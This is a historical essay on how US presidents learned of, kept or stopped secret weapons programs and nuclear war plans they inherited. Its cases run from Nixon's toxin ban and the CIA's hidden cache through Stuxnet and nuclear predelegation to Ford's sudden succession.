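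The order did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living things make. A toxin cannot reproduce, so officials could argue that it was a chemical, and within weeks they disagreed over whether the ban applied. Nixon settled the matter on 14 February 1970 by renouncing toxins as well. The written order that followed covered all toxins, including those made by chemical synthesis.

### Eleven grams in a vault

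In May 1975 CIA officers searching a storeroom of about 8 by 10 feet found 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. That September a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies, led by Frank Church of Idaho, opened its public hearings with the discovery.

The CIA had worked with a special division at Fort Detrick since 1952. In testimony printed in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), CIA director William Colby said that the Army had developed poisons and devices for the agency, including a dart launcher, and had stored germs and toxins for its possible use. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access. Colby knew of one operation for which the agency had issued the shellfish toxin. Gary Powers, the U-2 pilot shot down over the Soviet Union in 1960, had carried it in a silver dollar so that he could kill himself.

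Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1969, knew about the stock at Fort Detrick. He briefed the council on Soviet weapons at its meeting on 18 November, after which Nixon remarked, "I hope we know more about ours than about theirs." The minutes contain nothing about the CIA's own stock. In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Ambassador Richard Helms* (1975), Helms said he did not recall telling the study group, Kissinger or Nixon about it during the review. He said the CIA did not normally reveal secret activities to such groups unless Kissinger or someone else specifically asked. He suggested that Nixon might have learned of the program as Eisenhower's vice president, but said he did not know.

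Helms accepted that the order applied to the CIA. He and his deputy for operations, Thomas Karamessines, agreed to end the program, and Karamessines orally instructed Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the technical division, to do so. Gottlieb reported that the job was done, and Helms did not have anyone search the agency's storerooms. He told the senators that an understanding among such trusted colleagues was "as good as writing it in letters of blood".

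Nathan Gordon, the chemist who ran the branch concerned, gave a different account. In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon*, he said that nobody had told him to search for or destroy the agency's biological agents, though he knew of Nixon's announcements. He went to Fort Detrick in February 1970 to end the project, leaving the CIA's stock to the Army. Some days later, he said, the Army's project officer called to offer him the CIA's 5 grams of shellfish toxin before listing the rest for destruction. Gordon consulted his two colleagues, accepted, and had the toxin put in a freezer in the vault without telling any of his superiors. The Army had evidently added about the same amount from its own supply.

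Gordon said in his defense that he considered the toxin a chemical, and so outside the ban on biological weapons. His own draft memorandum of 16 February, two days after Nixon's second announcement, weakens this defense because it included shellfish poison in a "contingency plan" to move the CIA's stockpile of biological warfare agents to a private laboratory. Gordon agreed at the hearing that he had known the Army was about to destroy the stockpile. Gottlieb rejected the plan. Colby reported a simpler motive from an interview with the retired branch chief, who thought it made no sense to destroy a toxin that had been so costly and difficult to extract.

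Helms called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. Judged by the amount kept, he was largely right, since the Army destroyed its own stocks and the CIA's project ended. Wampler says the CIA also kept anthrax and smallpox in violation of the ban, but Colby testified that Defense Department records showed the Army had destroyed everything held for the agency in 1970 except the shellfish toxin and the venom. Wampler may be listing what Fort Detrick held for the CIA before the destruction.

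The case is still worrying as a test of the CIA's controls. Nixon never learned of the stock during the review, so neither he nor Kissinger could ask what had become of it. Kissinger sent the disposal order to the Pentagon, and the CIA officers who knew about the exception decided for themselves whether the ban applied. Helms said that White House restrictions on secret papers meant Gordon would probably never have seen the toxin order. Gordon testified that he would have destroyed the toxin if he had seen it. No audit found the toxin. In 1975 Colby repeatedly ordered employees to report questionable past activities, and a CIA officer who was not directly involved pointed him to the Fort Detrick project.

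A president ending a compartmented program therefore needs someone with access to every compartment, and no stake in any, to inspect the stocks. Nixon relied on the agencies to report on themselves. That worked for almost all of the stock, but he had no way of knowing what remained.

### Carter, the B-1 and stealth

The Air Force wanted the B-1, a supersonic bomber, to replace the B-52. The program was public and had a large lobby, and Rockwell, the main contractor, spread the work across many states. By 1976 the prototypes were flying, and the Air Force planned a fleet of 244. Gerald Ford wanted to start production, but many in Congress thought such a large commitment should wait for the winner of the election. Congress limited production spending to $87 million a month until 1 February 1977.

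The limit worked about as its supporters intended. Ford's Pentagon signed the first production contracts in December, after he had lost, but Carter inherited a program that was still small enough to stop. As a candidate he had called the bomber a waste of money. He asked Harold Brown, his Secretary of Defense and a former Secretary of the Air Force, to review it. The options ranged from buying the full fleet to buying none and arming the old B-52s with cruise missiles, which are small pilotless aircraft that a bomber can launch from outside the enemy's defenses. Independent analysts, including two at the Brookings Institution in 1976, had already argued publicly for the last option.

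On 30 June 1977 Carter announced that he would not put the B-1 into production. He cited cost and the promise of cruise missiles, but continued the test program in case the alternatives failed. The House of Representatives narrowly upheld the cancellation.

Carter also had a reason for his B-1 decision that he could not discuss. Under Ford, the Pentagon's advanced research agency had sponsored a competition to build a stealth aircraft, shaped to reflect very little radar energy back to its source. Lockheed won in 1976. William Perry, Carter's chief of Pentagon research, recalled that the agency's director told him about the work soon after Perry arrived. Ben Rich, who led the Lockheed team, wrote in his memoir that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, visited the company shortly before the B-1 decision. Rich wrote that he was sure stealth had determined Carter's choice.

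Rich was not in a position to know what Carter was thinking, and he had reason to believe his own project had mattered. By June 1977 Lockheed had tested models on the ground, but its small demonstrator, Have Blue, did not fly until December. A stealth bomber was still only an idea. The cruise missile was further along and can explain the B-1's cancellation on its own. Stealth probably made the decision easier, since Carter and Brown knew a better bomber might be possible within fifteen years.

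Carter then sped up the secret work on stealth aircraft by ordering the F-117, and the Pentagon began studying a larger stealth bomber. Members of Congress without access to the program were still debating whether the country had anything to replace the B-1.

### The secret comes out, and Reagan buys both

In August 1980, while Reagan was attacking Carter for cancelling the B-1, several news organizations reported that the Pentagon had a way to make aircraft nearly invisible to radar. Brown and Perry confirmed the reports at a press conference on 22 August. Brown argued that the program had grown too large for the Pentagon to keep its existence secret, and that a limited confirmation would protect the details.

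Reagan accused the administration of giving away a military secret for votes. Samuel Stratton, a Democrat who led a House investigating subcommittee, held hearings and sharply criticized his own party's administration. Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of *Armed Forces Journal*, testified that the Pentagon had persuaded him to hold back a story on stealth in 1978, and that Perry had helped him with one just before the press conference. This is good evidence that officials wanted the news out that August, but not that they caused the earlier leaks, and Brown's argument about the size of the program was reasonable. The details stayed secret, including the existence of the F-117.

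By Reagan's first year, Congress had told the Pentagon to develop a new bomber for deployment by 1987. The main candidates were a revised B-1, an enlarged version of an existing smaller bomber, and a stealth aircraft. Critics of the B-1 wanted to go straight to the stealth aircraft. On 2 October 1981 Reagan ordered 100 B-1s for the 1980s and continued developing the stealth bomber for the 1990s. The B-1 entered service in 1986. The stealth bomber, the B-2, first flew in 1989, and the Air Force got 21 of the 132 it had planned.

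Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber lasted a little over four years. He acted before growing production made the program harder to cancel, but test flights continued, which made it easier for Reagan to restart. Neither president seriously considered stopping work on stealth aircraft.

### Obama and the centrifuges at Natanz

The cyber operation against Iran is the clearest reported case of an outgoing president personally asking his successor to keep a secret weapon. The account comes mainly from *New York Times* reporter David Sanger, who published it in the newspaper and in his book *Confront and Conceal* in June 2012. He relied on anonymous American, European and Israeli officials.

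According to Sanger, Bush approved the operation, codenamed Olympic Games, in 2006. He was unwilling to accept an Iranian bomb or to start another war to prevent one. American and Israeli programmers wrote software to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. Days before the 2009 inauguration, Bush met Obama alone and urged him to preserve this operation and the drone strikes in Pakistan. Obama kept both going. In his first months he ordered more attacks on the plant, and every few weeks he reviewed the results and next steps with the officials running the operation.

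Sanger also writes that in the summer of 2010 the software, which security companies named Stuxnet, escaped from Natanz and spread across the internet. Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down. They told him that it was unclear how much the Iranians understood and that the attacks were still working, and he let the attacks continue.

Independent researchers have confirmed much of the technical story. Symantec, an American security company, found that the code briefly drove the machines' motors far above their normal speed, and weeks later slowed them almost to a stop, while showing operators normal readings. The company later identified an earlier version from Bush's presidency. Inspectors' reports show that Iran took roughly a thousand centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. Iran's president admitted in 2010 that software had caused problems with some centrifuges.

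The accounts of what Bush said to Obama and what Obama ordered rest on unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted Obama to look tough in an election year. Technical evidence can't confirm either account. General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI during its investigation of the leak, and Obama pardoned him in January 2017. The prosecution gives Sanger's account limited support because it implies that the reporting contained real secrets, but it doesn't confirm any particular scene.

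The effect on Iran's program is also disputed. Officials told Sanger that the operation had set it back by one and a half to two years. Some outside experts were more skeptical, because Iran quickly replaced the damaged machines and its output of enriched uranium recovered.

### Missiles that kept failing

In March 2017 Sanger and his colleague William Broad reported that Trump had inherited a program to sabotage North Korean missile launches. Obama had reportedly ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks meant to make the missiles fail in their first seconds of flight. The account again relied on unnamed officials, from both administrations. Trump could escalate the attacks, negotiate, or strike the launch sites. The advice he received on the program and any orders he gave are not publicly known. That April he declined to tell a television interviewer whether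 the United States was behind the launch failures.

The Musudan, a medium-range missile, failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016, but it is hard to prove that sabotage was the cause. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, pointed out that many other North Korean missiles flew well that year. New designs often fail, and poor manufacturing would explain the Musudan's failures. North Korea changed its engines and in July 2017 successfully tested two missiles of intercontinental range. If the operation did work on the Musudan, it gave Trump a few extra months at most.

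### Why some programs survived the review

Both programs that a new president openly stopped had opponents inside the government. Laird, who was responsible for the biological weapons, wanted to get rid of them, and the Joint Chiefs defended them only weakly. The B-1 had much stronger supporters, but it also had critics in Congress, peace groups campaigned against it, and the new president had already taken a position against it. No organization is known to have similarly opposed stealth or Olympic Games. Few people knew about either, and most of those who did were working on them.

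Having a substitute also made it easier to stop a program. Nixon could rely on nuclear and chemical weapons, and Carter on cruise missiles. Obama had less attractive substitutes for Olympic Games. Sanctions and diplomacy could continue alongside it, and his officials feared that if it ended, Israel might bomb Natanz and draw the United States into a war. A new president might well have kept the operation even after a wide and skeptical review.

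The reviews also involved different groups of people. Eight offices attended Kissinger's meeting in October 1969, and scientists with no stake in the program also gave their views. The B-1 was debated in Congress, in the press and during an election. In Sanger's account, Obama heard about Olympic Games from the president who had started it and then from the officials running it, and he could not easily have asked an outsider whether it was wise. Stealth went through a similarly closed process and produced aircraft that most military experts consider a success. A narrow review therefore doesn't always lead to a bad decision, but it makes mistakes harder to catch, as happened on a small scale with the CIA's toxin.

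### What the surviving records leave out

Nobody can tell from these cases how often new presidents stop secret programs. Presidents who cancel something unpopular tend to announce it, as Nixon did, and later governments have little reason to keep the records secret. Even so, the government released the main report of the 1969 review in 1996 and again in 1997 with different passages blacked out, and Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. When a president quietly ends a program the public has never heard of, the papers may stay classified for decades.

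Continued programs become public in other ways. The Pentagon revealed the F-117 when it became too widely used to hide. Stuxnet became public because it escaped, and the North Korean operation because officials talked. A program that continued without an accident or a leak may still be secret. Some records no longer exist. Colby told the Church Committee that the CIA had destroyed the files of its drug program in January 1973, and that papers on the Fort Detrick project might have been among them.

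## Have presidents in office been kept from details of their own programs?

The CIA chemist who kept shellfish toxin after Nixon renounced it did not tell his superiors or the president. The declassified record contains few cases of such complete concealment. More often, officials briefed a president but left out something important, or the president could have asked for more and did not. The best evidence concerns nuclear weapons, because William Burr and his colleagues at the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, have spent decades getting the papers released.

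### Permission given in advance

On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, showed him the contents of the president's emergency satchel, later known as the football. According to Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, one book inside covered "existing advance authorizations for the use of atomic weapons". Kennedy learned from Eisenhower, who had approved these authorizations, that some generals and admirals could already use nuclear weapons without asking the president.

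Eisenhower used predelegation, which gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, so that the United States could respond if a surprise attack killed him or cut him off. In late 1956 he allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory, and in May 1957 he approved broader guidelines. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of detailed instructions for the top commanders to late 1959.

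Commanders could use this authority only in a major attack, and only while they had no time or no means to reach the president. If the Soviets struck the United States, the head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, could order an attack on Soviet territory. Commanders overseas could use nuclear weapons against the forces attacking them, but not against the Soviet Union itself unless the United States was also under attack. An assault on American troops abroad did not have to be nuclear, as Burr (2001) notes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. If Soviet tanks overran the US Army in West Germany, its commander could reply with nuclear weapons.

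Eisenhower worked on the drafts himself, tightening the language so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He was especially concerned that commanders not pass the authority down without his approval. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command for the RAND Corporation around 1960, later wrote that its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had done so because his headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day. The claim rests largely on Ellsberg's recollection. If he was right, Eisenhower did not know how many officers held the power he had delegated, and Kennedy could not have learned it from the book in the satchel.

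In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him about these "decisions-in-advance". Bundy wrote that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they remained in force during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. According to Burr, he did so because he did not want to overturn a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day landings.

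Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara also had doubts after the Cuban crisis. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. But in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version, and Johnson did.

That autumn Johnson's Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation. Johnson knew about the program but misled voters by denying that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson never corrected the record.

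Johnson may have understood less about the instructions than his approval implied. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, published the notes of a meeting on 14 October 1968 at which Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, described the orders then in force. If the president was dead or missing, commanders were to respond to an attack with a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of them had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Clifford and the Joint Chiefs wanted commanders to be able to make a limited response against the country that had attacked, and to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy, said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

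Johnson had accepted the 1964 instructions on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. That may have been accurate, but he would not have learned from it that China could be destroyed in response to a Soviet attack. The surviving papers do not show whether anyone told him this in 1964, and Burr cannot explain why the change took so long.

The commanders were briefed on the new instructions on 4 November 1968, the day before Nixon won the election. Johnson's staff apparently passed the papers to Henry Kissinger, but it is not known whether Nixon changed the policy. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, found that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that Clinton's White House would not discuss predelegation in 1998, though other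 sources said that parts of it survived.

### What Kennedy saw of the war plan

Kennedy also inherited SIOP-62, the war plan the Joint Chiefs had approved in the last weeks of Eisenhower's term. In 1961, as the Berlin crisis grew, his adviser Arthur Schlesinger told him in a memorandum that he was "entitled to know concretely what nuclear war is likely to mean" before anyone asked him to start one (quoted in The American Prospect, 1994).

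The Joint Chiefs had already estimated in a June 1961 report that a full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China, and more than two million in Poland. The report went to McNamara so that Bundy could answer questions from Dean Acheson, the former Secretary of State, who was advising on Berlin.

Kennedy received a formal briefing on 13 September. The text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962* (1961), explains that planners had started with more than 80,000 potential targets and chosen 3,729 installations. Many of these were close together, so 1,060 aiming points covered them all. The plan had 14 options, which differed in how long the forces had to prepare, and none was a small attack. With 15 minutes' warning, the United States could launch 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. With 14 hours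 or more, it could launch 2,244, carrying 3,267.

The briefer did tell Kennedy that he could spare most targets in the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, or order the forces not to aim directly at cities. But the briefer warned of "grave risks", because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Later bombers depended on earlier ones to destroy the air defenses along their routes, and weapons held in reserve might not survive. Officers also had no quick way to rework the plan once the order had gone out. The briefer said that limiting the attack to military targets had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure", because so many of those targets were near cities and fallout would spread.

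The Chiefs told Kennedy frankly how rigid the plan was but were vague about its consequences. The only estimate of deaths in the released text is that there would be "many millions", even if an attack avoided cities. Censors removed the charts, so Kennedy may have seen more figures there. If he did not, the Chiefs gave him a much less precise answer than they had given his staff three months earlier.

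Within a week Kennedy's military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, sent the Chiefs a list of questions that reflected the president's concerns, including whether an attack could exclude urban areas. In January 1962 Kennedy asked the Chiefs what the plan meant for Poland. Their reply was still secret nearly fifty years later, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

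Kennedy did not keep the plan in his office. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1962 version quotes a memorandum in which his naval aide wrote that General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told Kennedy that the president could not carry out the plan without consulting the Defense Department. For that reason, the president's satchel lacked some information, which censors have removed from the note. In September 1962, after another briefing, Lemnitzer suggested keeping the president's own briefing book in the Chiefs' war room at the Pentagon. He wrote that the book was extremely sensitive, needed frequent updating, and could reach the White House in a few minutes.

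Those reasons were sensible, but under the arrangement Kennedy had to ask the Pentagon for the book he would need to check its advice. The football now includes information on the war plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*.

### Seven years to get a smaller option

McNamara's revision, SIOP-63, gave the president more choices, but they were still enormous attacks. Nixon was briefed on a later version at the Pentagon on 27 January 1969, a week after his inauguration. It had five options, three for striking first and two for retaliating. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr 2005) reports that the briefing startled Nixon and Kissinger, partly because they could not believe that any president would use the options in a crisis. In 1971 the smallest option needed about 3,200 bombs and warheads, and the largest about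 4,200.

In May Nixon took part in a test exercise aboard the airborne command post. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that it was "pretty scary" and that Nixon asked many questions about the number of deaths.

Kissinger began asking the Pentagon to plan smaller attacks that a president could credibly threaten. The Joint Chiefs replied in 1969 that the existing plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum.

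In March 1970 Kissinger flew to Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska to learn more about the nuclear war plan. General Bruce Holloway, who led both the command and the planning staff, reported to the Joint Chiefs that Kissinger had been interested in the plan's flexibility, and that "certain aspects" of the plan "were deliberately not gone into".

This is unusually direct evidence that officers withheld part of a weapons plan from the White House, though from Kissinger rather than Nixon. Holloway told his military superiors. What he left out is unclear. Kissinger would have had little use for details such as bomber routes, but the rules for choosing targets would have been central to his work.

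The officers were only partly responsible for the delay that followed. In July 1970 Kissinger raised what he called the "horror strategy" with Nixon, who showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked the Joint Chiefs for an analysis that August and received it the following spring. He set up a further panel in early 1972. A year later Philip Odeen of Kissinger's staff wrote that nuclear policy had "for too long" been "out of the President's control".

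In April 1973 Holloway's successor, General John Meyer, told a visitor from the arms control agency that designing limited options would require a presidential directive. Nixon did not sign one until 17 January 1974, five years after his first briefing. Planners needed two more years to revise the war plan, and the new version, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976, when Gerald Ford was president. As late as 1973, the smallest option in recent versions of the plan used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*.

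Officials also had serious objections to small attacks. An early Pentagon study found American command centers were unlikely to survive long enough to manage a limited nuclear war. State Department planners feared leaders with smaller options might become overconfident about controlling a war, and the CIA's director thought one side could escalate through a misunderstanding. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?*, Kissinger found many of the limited options too timid when they began to appear in 1974. He feared a mild strike would encourage the enemy to persist.

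Later, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan had no reliable way of finding out whether their orders had changed the nuclear targets. Burr writes that both issued guidance on sparing cities and on limited attacks, but the planning staff in Omaha developed the plans without reference to it. Pentagon civilians gained some control of the process only in the mid-1980s, and no thorough civilian review took place until after the Cold War. Many of the relevant documents are still classified, so it is uncertain how far the plans departed from the guidance.

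### The plan for Khe Sanh

Johnson learned in 1968 that his commanders were preparing for the possible use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam. North Vietnamese troops were massing around Khe Sanh, an American base near the border, and he dreaded a defeat there. On 31 January a military aide on his National Security Council staff suggested to General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the question of nuclear weapons might come up.

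When Wheeler asked his commanders the next day, Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, replied that planning was already "well underway". A group in Okinawa was working on it under the codename Fracture Jaw. Milonopoulos (2018), in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, concludes from the White House files that this work seems to have begun without Johnson or his top security officials knowing.

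On 2 February Rostow advised Johnson to act early so that the generals would never have to ask him for nuclear weapons. Rostow did not mention the plan, because he either did not know of it or feared Johnson's reaction. Johnson spoke to Wheeler that evening. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, replied in a message to Johnson that nuclear weapons should not be needed but could become "active candidates" if the situation changed dramatically. The next day Rostow took the blame for allowing his aide to raise the subject informally.

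The planners continued, and on 7 February Sharp called their plan "conceptually sound". Two days later Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview that he knew of demands for nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Johnson was furious when he discovered how far the work had gone, and had it shut down. On 12 February Sharp ordered an end to it and told everyone involved not to reveal even that a plan had existed.

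The documents do not prove that anyone set out to deceive Johnson. Each message he received was defensible, and his commanders stopped when he told them to. But although he had known since 2 February that nuclear weapons were under discussion, he learned that officers had written a detailed plan only because of press rumors. When he told reporters on 16 February that, as far as he knew, the Chiefs had never considered or recommended using the weapons, he was careful to say nothing about planning.

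### The germ projects of September 2001

On 4 September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed three secret biological projects in the *New York Times*. Two had been carried out under Clinton. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. In Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists could do the same. The plant produced harmless microbes. The third project, Jefferson, was a plan by the Pentagon's intelligence agency to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified and that might defeat the American vaccine. The Bush administration confirmed that it intended to go ahead with Jefferson.

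Officials presented all three as defensive. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows countries to keep small amounts of germs for protective purposes but prohibits equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. Government lawyers had disagreed about whether copying a bomblet to study it broke that rule. A president might reasonably have expected to settle that question himself, since the United States had led the way to the treaty by renouncing the weapons in 1969.

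It is hard to establish how much Clinton's White House knew, partly because the reporters relied largely on unnamed officials. Some of Clinton's staff reportedly knew about the bomblet, while others who worked on germ weapons policy had not heard of the Nevada plant. No public document shows whether Clinton himself knew about either project. He was interested in the subject, and in April 1998 he invited scientists to the White House to discuss the threat of germ attacks. But the projects were small, and an agency that considered its work legal and defensive had little reason to tell him about it.

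### What Congress hears

Congress could, in principle, learn of programs that the White House does not know about. Since 1987 the law has required the Pentagon to notify Congress of new special access programs, but it does not require anyone to tell the president. Normally only eight members of Congress are told about a waived program, and they may be the only elected officials who know that it exists.

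The eight can question the Pentagon and try to cut the program's funding, but they cannot raise it in open debate or ask an expert who is not on the access list whether the claims they hear are plausible. This law covers only the Defense Department, so it did not apply to the CIA's bomblet project. The CIA reports to Congress under separate intelligence laws.

These members also depend on the same reports as the officials who brief them. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft the Navy was developing as a special access program, was on schedule. By June the contractors had admitted that it was late and would cost far more than planned. A Navy inquiry found that managers had played down signs of trouble in their reports to superiors. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. He had not lied to Congress, but neither he nor the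 committees had an independent source of information about the program.

### How much does a president need to know?

No president could absorb every program and still have much time for anything else. Officials and officers are supposed to handle the details. Milonopoulos finds Fracture Jaw alarming but accepts that the military has to plan for using nuclear weapons if American threats are to be believed. Eisenhower, who understood war better than any other president of the period, deliberately delegated some of his authority to commanders he trusted greatly. Some secrecy also protects the president's options. The war plan might fail if an enemy learned the bombers' routes, and the president would gain nothing by memorizing them.

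This argument justifies leaving out details that would not change a president's decision, but it works less well for the omissions in these cases. Johnson changed the instructions on China the day after his advisers explained them, and he stopped Fracture Jaw within days of learning how far it had gone. Nixon and Kissinger wanted a different war plan as soon as they saw the options. The White House aide who prompted Wheeler's inquiries about Khe Sanh had urged Wheeler to keep any plans "very very very closely held".

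## What happens when the handover is sudden, delayed or disputed?

Since Truman, two vice presidents have taken over in the middle of a term. Lyndon Johnson had no warning in November 1963, and Kennedy's staff had kept him away from the most sensitive intelligence. Gerald Ford had eight weeks of quiet preparation before August 1974, because the director of central intelligence thought Richard Nixon might not finish his term.

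### Dallas

Under Eisenhower, Vice President Nixon had his own aide with an emergency satchel, or "football". The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) notes that Kennedy did not give Johnson either. On 22 November 1963 an Army warrant officer, Ira Gearhart, was carrying the president's football near the back of the motorcade in Dallas. When he learned that Kennedy was dead, he moved into the hospital suite where Johnson had been sitting. The Pentagon did not know where Gearhart was for part of that day, but he was aboard Air Force One when Johnson took the oath. General Chester Clifton, a White House military aide, was the first to tell Johnson that the football existed.

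For a short time, the United States had a president who did not know how he would order a nuclear strike. Eisenhower's advance instructions to commanders covered part of this gap. The CIA also prepared for a possible crisis. According to its *Summary of OSA Activities for Week Ending 23 November 1963* (1963), the office that ran the agency's spy planes cancelled all leave and told its detachments abroad to be ready to deploy within twelve hours of a final order.

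Air Force chief of staff Curtis LeMay wanted to teach President Johnson the nuclear war plan through a special exercise that simulated the intelligence and decisions he would face in a real attack, but Johnson was not interested. In 1964, a general from the Joint Staff gave Johnson his first briefing on the plan, covering five decisions a president would have to make and how many people would die. Two of Johnson's aides wrote that he seemed absorbed and asked especially about casualties. He also asked what would happen if a crisis came while he was in the air. General Earle Wheeler replied that the Chiefs would reach him by radio, and implied that Clifton or another aide would help him interpret the problem.

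Those aides would have had an incomplete picture. While officers still hoped to hold the exercise, Andrew Goodpaster, who had briefed Kennedy on the satchel and now directed the Joint Staff, wanted White House staff to watch it. He warned the briefers not to mention the commanders' advance authority in front of the staff.

Johnson learned about secret aircraft much sooner. John McCone, the CIA's director, met him almost every day for the first two or three weeks and told him about the A-12, a spy plane that could fly at three times the speed of sound. It first flew in the spring of 1962 from a secret base in Nevada, according to McIninch's CIA history, *The Oxcart Story*. By November 1963 Lockheed had built several. According to Helgerson, two cabinet secretaries had urged Kennedy to announce the aircraft, and he had been inclined to agree. Johnson postponed the announcement and told McCone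 to get as many built and deployed as possible. He revealed the plane in February 1964, but called it the A-11, the name of an earlier design.

Within weeks of taking office, Johnson had made a decision about a half-finished secret aircraft he had inherited. McCone brought this about by seeing him every morning. The generals had offered Johnson an exercise, which was easier to refuse than McCone's daily visits, and no president took part in one until Jimmy Carter. According to the Arms Control Association, vice presidents have had their own aide with a nuclear football only since the late 1970s.

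### Ford's first afternoon

William Colby, the CIA's director since 1973, decided in the late spring of 1974 that Ford should know everything Nixon knew. "We didn't want another situation like when Truman was unaware of the Manhattan project," he told Helgerson. On 12 June Ford visited CIA headquarters and heard about operations as well as foreign news. From 1 July a CIA officer brought him the President's Daily Brief early each morning. Henry Kissinger, by then Secretary of State as well as national security adviser, was furious when he discovered that Colby had arranged this without telling him.

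Ford took the oath at noon on 9 August 1974. According to the State Department, Nixon's former military assistant briefed him that afternoon on the SIOP, the US plan for nuclear war. The same day, Ford sent Defense Secretary James Schlesinger a memorandum that put into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency, under procedures that dated from Eisenhower's presidency.

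These were almost certainly the predelegation orders. Ford's memorandum suggests that a new president had to endorse them personally, which gave each president a chance to reconsider them. Ford endorsed them within hours. A delay that day might have left commanders unsure of their authority.

### The submarine was already in the hold

The best-known secret operation that Ford inherited was Project Azorian, a CIA attempt to raise a Soviet submarine. It was an intelligence operation, not a weapons program, though its targets included a nuclear missile. The submarine, K-129, had sunk in March 1968 about 1,560 miles northwest of Hawaii, in water more than three miles deep. The CIA built a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, and disguised it as a deep-sea mining vessel owned by the industrialist Howard Hughes. The plan was to lower a giant claw on a string of pipes, grip the wreck and lift it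 into the ship's hold. Early estimates put the chance of success at 10 percent.

*Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) reproduces the CIA's internal history of the operation. In 1972 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Navy all recommended cancelling it because of its cost, the political risk and doubts about the value of the intelligence. Nixon ordered it to continue. He approved the mission on 7 June 1974, on condition that work at the site did not start until he had left a summit in Moscow. The ship arrived on 4 July, the day after he left, and began lifting on 1 August. The crew secured what they had raised on 8 August, the day Nixon announced his resignation, and sailed for Hawaii the next day.

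Ford remembered it differently, writing in his memoirs that on his second morning as president his advisers told him the ship was "on station and ready to drop the claws". He told Helgerson in 1993 that the operation was a gamble and that he had been convinced "we had to take the risk". Many accounts therefore describe Ford deciding in his first hours whether to continue the operation.

The risky part of the 1974 submarine recovery happened entirely under Nixon, in the last week of his presidency, after two Soviet ships had spent nearly two weeks of July watching the work. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* records Ford's first meeting with the council, at which he asked Colby for the latest on "our ship project in the Pacific". Colby answered that the claw's tines had been damaged and part of the submarine lost. The rest was inside the ship, which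 was already on its way to Hawaii, and he thought it might take 30 days to find out what they had.

The minutes also show a small risk of a sudden handover. Ford raised the project in front of several of his new White House staff, and Schlesinger pointed out that someone would now have to brief them all on the "extreme security precautions". Either nobody had told Ford which of his staff were on the access list, or he had forgotten.

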